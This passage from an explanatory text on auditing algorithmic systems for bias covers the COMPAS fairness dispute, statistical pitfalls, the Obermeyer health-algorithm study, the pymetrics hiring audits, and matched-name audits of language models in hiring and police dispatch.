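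- **False negative rate (FNR):** the reoffenders whom the tool did not flag, divided by all reoffenders. The true positive rate (TPR) is 1 minus this figure.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the people flagged who did reoffend, divided by everyone flagged.
- **Calibration:** a tool is calibrated across groups if people with the same score go on to reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. Equal PPV is a cruder version of this for a tool with only two results, flagged and not flagged.

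These measures were central to a well-known argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) examined it for the news organisation ProPublica in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, they obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. They matched the scores to court and jail records, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The base rates here, meaning the share of each group who reoffended, are calculated from their published counts.

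| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because it was calibrated. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recount this reply in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, where they used a single auditing program to confirm each side's claim under that side's own definition of fairness.

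The calibration was only approximate. Among people with low scores, about 35 per cent of Black defendants and 29 per cent of white defendants reoffended. But even with perfect calibration, it would have been hard to equalise the error rates.

Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. The number who reoffend is N × p, and the tool correctly flags N × p × TPR of them. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. Multiplying gives the number of false flags. Dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

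FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.7 in each of two groups of 1,200 people. In the group with a base rate of 50 per cent, 600 people reoffend. The tool flags 420 of them and 280 of the 600 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 47 per cent. In the group with a base rate of 25 per cent, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 210 of them and 140 of the other 900, a false positive rate of about 16 per cent. The tool is therefore three times as likely to flag people who do not reoffend if they are in the higher-rate group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders.

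When base rates differ, an imperfect tool that flags anyone correctly cannot have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate across groups. A designer could equalise the false positive rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but at least one of the other measures would then differ. Much of the COMPAS disparity follows from this arithmetic. If the tool had had the same PPV and TPR for white defendants as for Black defendants, the formula would give white defendants a false positive rate of about 27 per cent, still far below the 45 per cent for Black defendants.

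So the two sides could both have calculated correctly. They disagreed about which errors matter most, and statistics can't settle that. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, since a score that is too high may keep him in jail. A judge deciding what a score of 8 means needs the scores to be calibrated.

The base rates are open to question because they count arrests, not crimes. ProPublica quotes researchers who studied another risk score and thought that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a tool can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate Black people's risk of offending.

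Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that the two-year dataset mistakenly kept some reoffenders whom a consistent two-year cut-off would have excluded. The extra reoffenders inflate the base rates and the PPV. They have much less effect on the false positive rate, which covers only people who did not reoffend, so the main disparity that ProPublica reported largely remains after the correction.

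### Many comparisons and small groups

The 5 per cent convention assumes a single comparison. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a tool that treats every group alike has a 64 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result. Reporting only that result would mislead readers, so the audit report should also give the number of tests.

One common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The auditor takes each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. The threshold for each p-value is 5 per cent multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then flags that result and all those ranked before it.

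With five jobs, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.018, 0.035, 0.041 and 0.20, four would pass the ordinary 0.05 test, but only the first two remain significant after the correction. Over many audits, the correction keeps the average share of false alarms among the flagged results to about 5 per cent.

The correction can change the findings a good deal. Bommasani and colleagues tested 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants and flagged 17.6 per cent of them before correction and 10.6 per cent after. For Hispanic applicants, the share fell from 6.1 to 0.8 per cent. They point out that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, because a regulator can choose which employers to investigate. It is reasonable to open an inquiry on the basis of an uncorrected result, though such a result is poor support for a public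 accusation.

Auditing intersections of attributes, such as sex and ethnicity, means running more tests on smaller groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,000 applicants leave an average of 25 in each, and some groups will have only two or three. Applying one fixed threshold to every group produces false alarms in the small groups and can miss real disparities in the large ones.

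*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes a Wald test, a close relative of the z-test, for large groups. For small ones it proposes a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a range of possible rates and updates it with the data. Suppose a tool recommends none of the eight people in a group. The textbook margin of error for that rate is zero, which wrongly implies that the tool would certainly never recommend anyone like them. A simple Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every rate as equally likely gives a more realistic 95 per cent range, from almost zero to about 34 per cent.

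*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a thesis that includes this work, recommends calculating the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. If an audit report includes this figure, readers can distinguish a group that the tool treats equally from one too small to test. An outside auditor who can send a tool as many test cases as needed is less limited by the size of real groups.

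### Missing and inferred group labels

All these calculations require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to, and records often lack this information. In the pymetrics data, about 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess it, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact because the count omits some affected applicants and some positions.

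Missing labels can also distort the rates themselves. The tool described earlier recommends 240 of 400 people in group A, or 60 per cent, and 45 of 100 in group B. If 25 of the 55 people it turned down in group B had left the race question blank, and everyone else had answered, the records would show 45 recommendations among 75 people in group B. That rate is also 60 per cent, so the disparity would disappear. This can happen without anyone concealing anything, if the people who skip the question tend to be those the tool scores poorly.

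When data on race or sex are missing, some auditors infer them from names, addresses or photographs. If the mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, they tend to make disparities look smaller, because each labelled group contains some members of the other. Suppose auditors mislabel 10 per cent of group A as B, and 20 per cent of group B as A. The 120 people labelled B would include 40 members of A, and their selection rate would be 50 per cent. The rate for those labelled A would be about 59 per cent. The impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold, although the tool's decisions had not changed.

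Inferring race from names can also exaggerate a disparity. People with distinctively Black names may face more discrimination than other Black applicants, and name-based methods identify them most reliably. An auditor who knows the actual race of even a small sample of people can measure the method's error rates and correct for them.

Recorded labels also have faults. The race categories in the COMPAS data came from the sheriff's office, not from the defendants. ProPublica also matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 cases found that 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. At pymetrics, applicants around the world chose from American racial categories, which may not describe them well.

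### Why a gap is not proof, and the danger of explaining it away

The direction of a disparity can depend on where an employer sets the cut-off for selection. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas on a scale of 1 to 5. When they counted only a 5 as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants, though the estimates were imprecise. When they counted 4 and above, white applicants did better, and at 3 and above there was almost no difference. Even a gap that persisted at every cut-off would not have shown that the model was biased, because the groups' qualifications may have differed.

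Recruitment also affects the ratio. An employer that advertises widely in group B may attract more beginners from it, which lowers the group's selection rate. If an employer is known for hostility toward group B, only the group's strongest candidates may apply, and the employer's ratio will look excellent.

In US law, a significant disparity is only the first step in a disparate impact case. As Raghavan and Kim explain, the employer may then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the applicants can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

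Comparing people with similar qualifications, the natural next step for an auditor, can hide discrimination. Suppose the tool in the opening example recommends 90 per cent of applicants with management experience and 40 per cent of those without it, regardless of group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With management experience | 144 of 160 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Without management experience | 96 of 240 (40%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
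| Everyone | 240 of 400 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

Adjusting for management experience reduces the disparity to zero. The difference in experience is a fair explanation if the job involves managing people and most of group B's applicants are early in their careers. But if earlier employers refused to promote people from group B, the difference reflects that bias, and adjusting for it removes the evidence. The table is identical in both cases, so the auditor has to find out whether the job needs management experience and how people come to have it.

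ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS is open to both criticisms. After adjusting for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, it found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score. The analysis grouped ages into only three bands, although age was the strongest predictor of the score. If Black defendants were younger than white defendants within each band, some of the effect attributed to race was due to age, and the 45 per cent figure is too high. But a record of prior crimes depends partly on whom the police chose to stop and arrest. If those choices were biased, adjusting for the record hides some of the racial disparity, and the figure is too low.

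## Audits that use records of real decisions

ProPublica audited COMPAS using real people's scores, recorded race and later arrests. In this kind of audit, the auditor obtains past scores or decisions with group labels, compares people who are similar in the factors that should determine the decision and, where possible, checks the scores against later outcomes. The Barcelona audit also used records, but those records lacked candidates' qualifications and reliable data on who was hired.

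Records show how a system treated the real people it was used on. An auditor who submits invented applicants learns much less about that, but can change one detail at a time and so be more certain what caused a difference in treatment. Records are also harder to get. ProPublica could make a public records request because a county held the scores. Such requests generally don't cover the files of private hospitals and employers, so the auditor usually needs the owner's consent.

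Records of later outcomes can be incomplete. An employer finds out how well its recruits do the job, but not how well the people it rejected would have done it. A decision can also change the outcome being predicted. For example, a patient with a high risk score may receive extra care and then stay well. In Smith's interview *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, suggests a partial remedy for hiring, in which employers regularly let a random group of applicants through the first screening and see how they do.

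### Health spending as a proxy for health

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. The aim was to find the patients most in need of care, but the algorithm predicted their costs. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

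At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the programme. Doctors considered whether to enrol their patients who scored above the 55th. The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their diagnoses, test results and insurance claims. They could therefore compare each score separately with the patient's health and with the cost of the patient's care in the year the score was meant to predict.

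Among patients with the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

The cost comparison showed almost no disparity. In the top 5 per cent of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked the scores only against cost, the software's target, would have found them well calibrated.

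Both results arose because the software used cost as a proxy for need. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so software that predicted cost accurately gave them lower scores, even though race was not an input. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues cite other research on why Black patients may receive less care. Possible reasons include poorer patients' difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. The gap in health may be wider than they measured, because patients need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits despite being sicker.

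The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation that swapped white patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it wherever the Black patient was sicker, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation relied on how ill each patient turned out to be, information no predictive model can have, and it moved only Black patients up and only white patients down. Ragnedda and Ruiu mistakenly attribute the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, which is a different exercise.

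The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data to test the effect of a different target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
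| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, a reasonable trade-off for a programme meant to help people manage their illnesses. Cost was still an understandable target, since the programme also aimed to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that its use was standard across the industry.

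Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, which is not statistically different from the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. An institution that relies on staff to catch a tool's errors would therefore benefit from checking whether staff catch them.

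The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished analysing the hospital's records. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When it tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. That figure comes from a test on existing data and does not measure any change in patients' care. The researchers hoped to bring the improvement into a later version through an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer.

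The software was Impact Pro, a UnitedHealth Group product. On 25 October 2019, the day the study was published, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company's chief executive. They called on UnitedHealth to show that the software did not discriminate by race or to stop using it, GovTech reported. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). US senators also sent questions to the federal agency that runs Medicare and to private insurers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias*.

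### Four million job applications

Obermeyer and colleagues used a deployer's records, which cover one institution. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from a vendor, pymetrics, and could follow the same people across employers. These records cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored every applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58.2 per cent of a position's applicants.

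Bommasani and colleagues treat the other applicants as rejected, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read. This assumption is probably right for most of them, but the researchers had no data on whom the employers interviewed or hired, and some clients received the scores in three or five tiers.

An earlier analysis by pymetrics pooled applications from all positions and found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately for a statistically significant ratio below 0.8.

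| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled recommendation rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction for multiple tests | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the row above | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

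The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants were about a tenth of those tested, but they received over a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Large positions attract more applications, and the test detects disparities more easily at large positions than at small ones.

Summaries of the study have misstated some of these figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, gives 10.62 per cent as a share of all the jobs in the dataset, but it is a share of the 772 positions with enough data to test. The figure for the rest is unknown. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says that 26 per cent of Black applicants applied to these positions. The 26 per cent refers to applications, and the figure for applicants is 30.7 per cent.

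Bommasani and colleagues also estimated how many recommendations applicants lost because of the disparity, which neither figure above measures. They calculated how many more applications the models would have recommended at the affected positions if every group had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group. The models would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants, or 7.45 per cent of all the applications they submitted, and 29,320 more from Asian applicants, or 3.75 per cent.

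The method compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, which makes large gaps somewhat more likely to arise by chance. This effect can't explain most of the disparity against Black applicants, because Hispanic applicants were about as numerous and went through the same comparison, yet adverse impact against them remained at only 0.8 per cent of positions after the correction.

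The disparities varied by occupation and rarely appeared between the sexes. After correction, the researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants at 16.7 per cent of the positions tested in computing and mathematics but 3.1 per cent of those in sales. They found it against women at 1.75 per cent of positions, which received less than 1 per cent of women's applications. When they combined sex with race, 44 per cent of Black women's applications and 35 per cent of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. These figures are higher than the one for all Black applicants partly because each group is now compared with the most successful of a larger number of groups.

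Race was missing for 59.83 per cent of applicants, and employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about it. The company told Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, who had audited it earlier in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), that over 75 per cent of players completed its demographic survey. Both figures could be right if many employers did not allow the survey. In that case, much of the missing data would belong to positions where no applicant was asked about race. Nobody could test those positions, but the missing data would not distort the rates at the others. Applicants who chose not to answer could still distort those rates in either direction.

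Many of the positions may also fall outside US employment law. Only 16 per cent of applicants said they lived in the United States, and more than half gave no country. The American threshold can still be used to measure disparity in positions outside US law, but it has no legal force for them.

The games did not collect names, CVs or race, so the disparities must have come from differences in how people played and how each model weighted those differences. Bana told Smith she guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pump up balloons that may pop, and a person who has known poverty may play it more cautiously. Bana also suggested that the disparities may have arisen because the models learned from each employer's current staff, who may not have been very diverse. The researchers have no causal evidence for either explanation.

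The researchers also could not measure whether the games predict good work, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers as well. Both questions matter in a disparate impact case. The study shows that the recommendations differed by race at particular jobs, which can be enough to start an investigation but does not prove that any employer broke the law.

### People rejected for every job

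Bommasani and colleagues also used the vendor's records to study systemic rejection, their term for a person being turned down for every position they apply to. When employers choose separately, an applicant rejected by one has a fresh chance with the next. A shared vendor may reduce that chance. pymetrics stored game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days, and in 42 cases employers shared the same model. Someone who applied to two employers with the same model in that period received the same score for both applications.

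Few people were in that position, so most of the analysis concerns different models from the same vendor. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8 per cent of applicants, about 3 per cent (0.418 to the fourth power) would have received none. The researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share of people with no recommendation exceeded that baseline for every number of applications they examined.

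The headline figure is that 4 per cent of people who applied to ten positions were rejected by all of them. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this represents about 21 people. About 84 per cent of applicants applied only once, so their records could not show repeated rejection. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people.

It is harder to show that the shared vendor caused the repeated rejections, because independent employers would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had made their applicants about equally appealing,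 apart from the traits they were testing, so there were few weak candidates for the companies to reject. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often separate employers would reject the same real people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that not knowing applicants' quality affects their finding on repeated rejections, though not the one on adverse impact.

Because the models always produce the same recommendation from the same game results, the researchers could also ask pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, a test that is impossible with human recruiters. They obtained usable results for 939 applicants. Every one of these applicants was recommended by at least 52 models, about 11 per cent.

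Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers next limited each person to models that shared applicants with those that had actually assessed the person, to approximate the jobs someone might realistically consider. A person would then have to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. Even a recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter.

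### Why an earlier audit reached a different conclusion

Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University examined pymetrics in the summer of 2020 and concluded that the company "passed the audit", subject to stated limits. Critics objected when pymetrics marketed the study as a third-party audit. The auditors called it a cooperative audit, because they were outsiders who had the company's help and access to its source code and internal documents. Pymetrics paid for the work, and four of its employees are co-authors on the published paper, which states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

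The audit checked whether pymetrics built its models as it had promised. Before deploying a model, the company was supposed to test it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players with equal proportions from each demographic group. It was supposed to release the model only if the impact ratios met the four-fifths rule. The auditors received the working files for seven completed models, but the data for only one. Pymetrics had chosen five of the seven at random from its recent work.

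The auditors confirmed that the code calculated the ratios correctly and did not feed race or sex into the models. They then posed as a dishonest employer and altered the employees' game results to try to get a biased model through. Either the test caught the model or the software corrected the bias. They also found that nothing in the software prevented a pymetrics data scientist from releasing an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a colleague, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

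When players left games unfinished, pymetrics filled in the missing results with the median for all players. This was a potential weakness because some groups had more gaps than others and the groups played differently. The auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps and found that the model they had data for still met the four-fifths rule at the cut-offs pymetrics used.

Wilson and colleagues tested models on a reference group before release, whereas Bommasani and colleagues looked at the people who later applied for each job. A model can do well on the reference group and badly on the applicants. Suppose it recommends 50 per cent of white players and 44 per cent of Black players in the reference group, a ratio of 0.88. The job may then attract a different mix of people, and the model may recommend 60 per cent of the white applicants and 45 per cent of the Black applicants. The ratio would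 then be 0.75, even though the company ran its test correctly.

The auditors warned that the results could be flawed if the bias group did not resemble a job's real applicants. They took some reassurance from the company's statement that it retested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. But the audit did not cover those later tests, combinations of race and sex, or whether the games measured anything relevant to a job.

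The adverse impact Bommasani and colleagues found raises doubts about how well the retesting worked, but it doesn't prove that pymetrics skipped it. Their data cover four years, so some of the 82 positions may have used models that the company later withdrew. An annual retest of a single position might also have included too few applicants to detect a disparity clear in the full records. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

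An employer that read only the 2021 paper could easily have concluded more than its findings supported. Bana told Smith that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice, and that buyers tend to take an audit's findings at face value.

### What the company agreed to

Both teams needed the company's consent and used a contract to protect their independence. Northeastern University received its full payment, as a grant, before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors kept the final say over what they wrote, gave pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before they discussed it publicly, and published the contract and budget.

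Bommasani and colleagues reproduce their agreement with the company at the end of their paper. The company had 30 days to review a draft and could require the researchers to remove its confidential information, but nothing else. It could not edit, restrict or veto the research, though it could delay publication by up to another 30 days to file a patent application. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems at once and have the researchers document its efforts.

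pymetrics kept one significant power, which it did not use. Either side could end the agreement on 30 days' notice, after which the researchers would have had to stop using the data. The terms on publication would have survived, but if the company had disliked the direction of the work, it could have stopped it before there was much to publish.

The agreement also barred the researchers from passing the data on and required them to delete it when their access ended on 31 December 2025, so anyone who wants to check the results now needs the vendor's permission. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

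## Testing a system with matched inputs

Bommasani and colleagues needed pymetrics's consent to start, but an auditor who can send a system invented cases needs much less from its owner. Anyone can send such cases to a general-purpose language model, a program that writes text in reply to an instruction (the prompt). Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, paid $14.68 for the online responses in an audit of 17 models. Much of the recent work therefore examines models such as GPT, Claude and Llama. Employers and hospitals may use products built on these models, but such tests do not cover the instructions, data and settings that each product adds.

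### Setting up the pairs

The auditor starts with base cases, such as CVs or patients' notes, and makes copies that differ only in a signal of group membership. The cases should be realistic and leave room for judgement. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain score in the notes. Two of their four models copied that score every time, so no disparity could appear, and the researchers removed the scores before the main test.

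Changing only the signal takes some care. Gaebler and colleagues gave each of their 801 Texas teaching applications a new name with matching pronouns and titles, and removed details that might contradict it, such as mentions of a husband. They also replaced the applicant's college with one picked at random from three Texas universities, because a historically Black college would have conflicted with a typically white name. To check that the models detected the signal, they asked them to state each applicant's race and sex. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time.

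An audit should give every group the same base cases, in random order. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran some hiring cases with reworded instructions for *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Black names appeared to do much worse than white ones. But in that subset, the Black names had been attached to weaker applications, and the difference fell from 0.32 to 0.01 when they compared matched applications. Order also affected the results when they asked models to rank four candidates. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, which was at least as large as any effect of race they measured on the rankings.

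Language models often answer the same prompt differently, so the auditor also needs to repeat identical queries. In the pain audit, the model Ministral 3 changed its decision about a strong opioid in 16.0 per cent of comparisons between identical prompts. When the patient's name changed to one from another group, the figure was 18.9 per cent. An auditor who published only the second figure would make the model look far more sensitive to identity than it was.

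A matched-input test compares the system's answers within each pair. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 models would advance applicants for real US job postings, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a typically Black or typically white name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, gave both applicants the same answer in all but 1,396 pairs. It advanced only the white-named applicant in 953 of those and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap in advancement rates is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would split roughly evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split this uneven.

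The auditor should also report the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked what their test could detect by adding disparities of known size to rankings of emergency patients. Their analysis measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48. It measured one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error included zero, so the test could easily miss a real disparity of that size.

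### The signal's effect and the disparity among applicants

A matched-pair test measures the effect of the signal the auditor changed. The disparity among real applicants can be quite different, because they also differ in experience, education and any other inputs the system uses. The pymetrics games, for example, did not collect names, so an auditor could not have found the disparities by swapping names.

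An employer could reach opposite conclusions about which group a model favours, depending on whether it ran only a matched test or looked only at its own records. In Gaebler and colleagues' matched test, GPT-3.5 rated synthetic Black and Hispanic applicants somewhat higher than otherwise identical white ones. Among the real applicants, however, white people did better at one of the selection cut-offs, although that estimate was imprecise.

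Hiding applicants' race and sex may not change the outcome either. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what was left. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote CVs that listed only English as a language and hinted at the applicant's background through activities and interests. Nine models always identified the background from the most explicit hints, but their success with the faintest hints ranged from 9 to 69 per cent. The models' scores for the same CVs hardly differed between groups, so a model may be able to infer someone's background without this noticeably affecting the score.

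### Language models in hiring

Gaebler and colleagues published an early audit of this kind in 2024. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to rate them from 1 to 5. The models rated women above men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones, though the racial differences were smaller in Mistral's models. The researchers plotted the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, and called them "moderate" without listing exact figures. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

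Gao and colleagues found that the direction of the bias depended on the model. The table gives results for six of their 14 models, in percentage points. A positive figure means the model favoured white or male applicants.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
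| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The last model's gaps are indistinguishable from zero. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white applicants, and the largest gap in favour of Black applicants was 3.01 points, in a small Llama model. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then moved models towards neutrality. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not test whether training caused the change. Their GPT-3.5 result is also the opposite of what Gaebler and colleagues found using a different task and perhaps a different version of the model.

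Vohra and Ravikiran tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The models shortlisted 56 per cent of candidates overall, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. The models rated Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which may be a small real effect. The study used only 12 base profiles in each field, so it is better evidence of how these models respond to names than of how they treat the range of real CVs.

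Audits of pay have found a disadvantage for women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. The average estimate was between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions in every model, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Besides name, title and pronouns, the versions differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the men's CVs and "empathetic" in the women's. In a follow-up with identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models playing the recruiter and one of four playing the expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Much of the original gap was therefore due to how the CVs described people, which is a reason to change one signal at a time.

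Which group appears disadvantaged can depend on which decision an auditor tests. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women than men with the same CV, and rated them as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. Some models recommended about 89 cents for women for every dollar they recommended for men. An audit of shortlisting alone would have missed this pay gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models also favoured women when the CVs and prompts were in Japanese, and that instructions to be fair did not remove the preference.

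The form of the question also affects the result. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two almost identical CVs, the apparent impact ratio was 0.39, which would suggest severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94 per cent of pairs equal and the disparity disappeared. They conclude that the forced choice had created the disparity, because the models overwhelmingly picked whichever CV came first. This is a good reason to reject 0.39 as a general measure of bias. But if an employer's tool has to fill one interview slot from two equal candidates, the auditor should test that forced choice too, listing each candidate first equally often.

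### Police dispatch

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models read transcripts of emergency calls and assign each call one of five priority levels. Each of the 15 scenarios had two versions, in both English and Mandarin. In the religion and race scenarios, only one version included a detail such as Islamic dress or a description of the suspect as a Black man. In the gender scenarios, the versions differed in whether a person was a woman or a man. The researchers ran each version 30 times per model and language, adding varied opening and closing phrases, which produced 19,800 responses.

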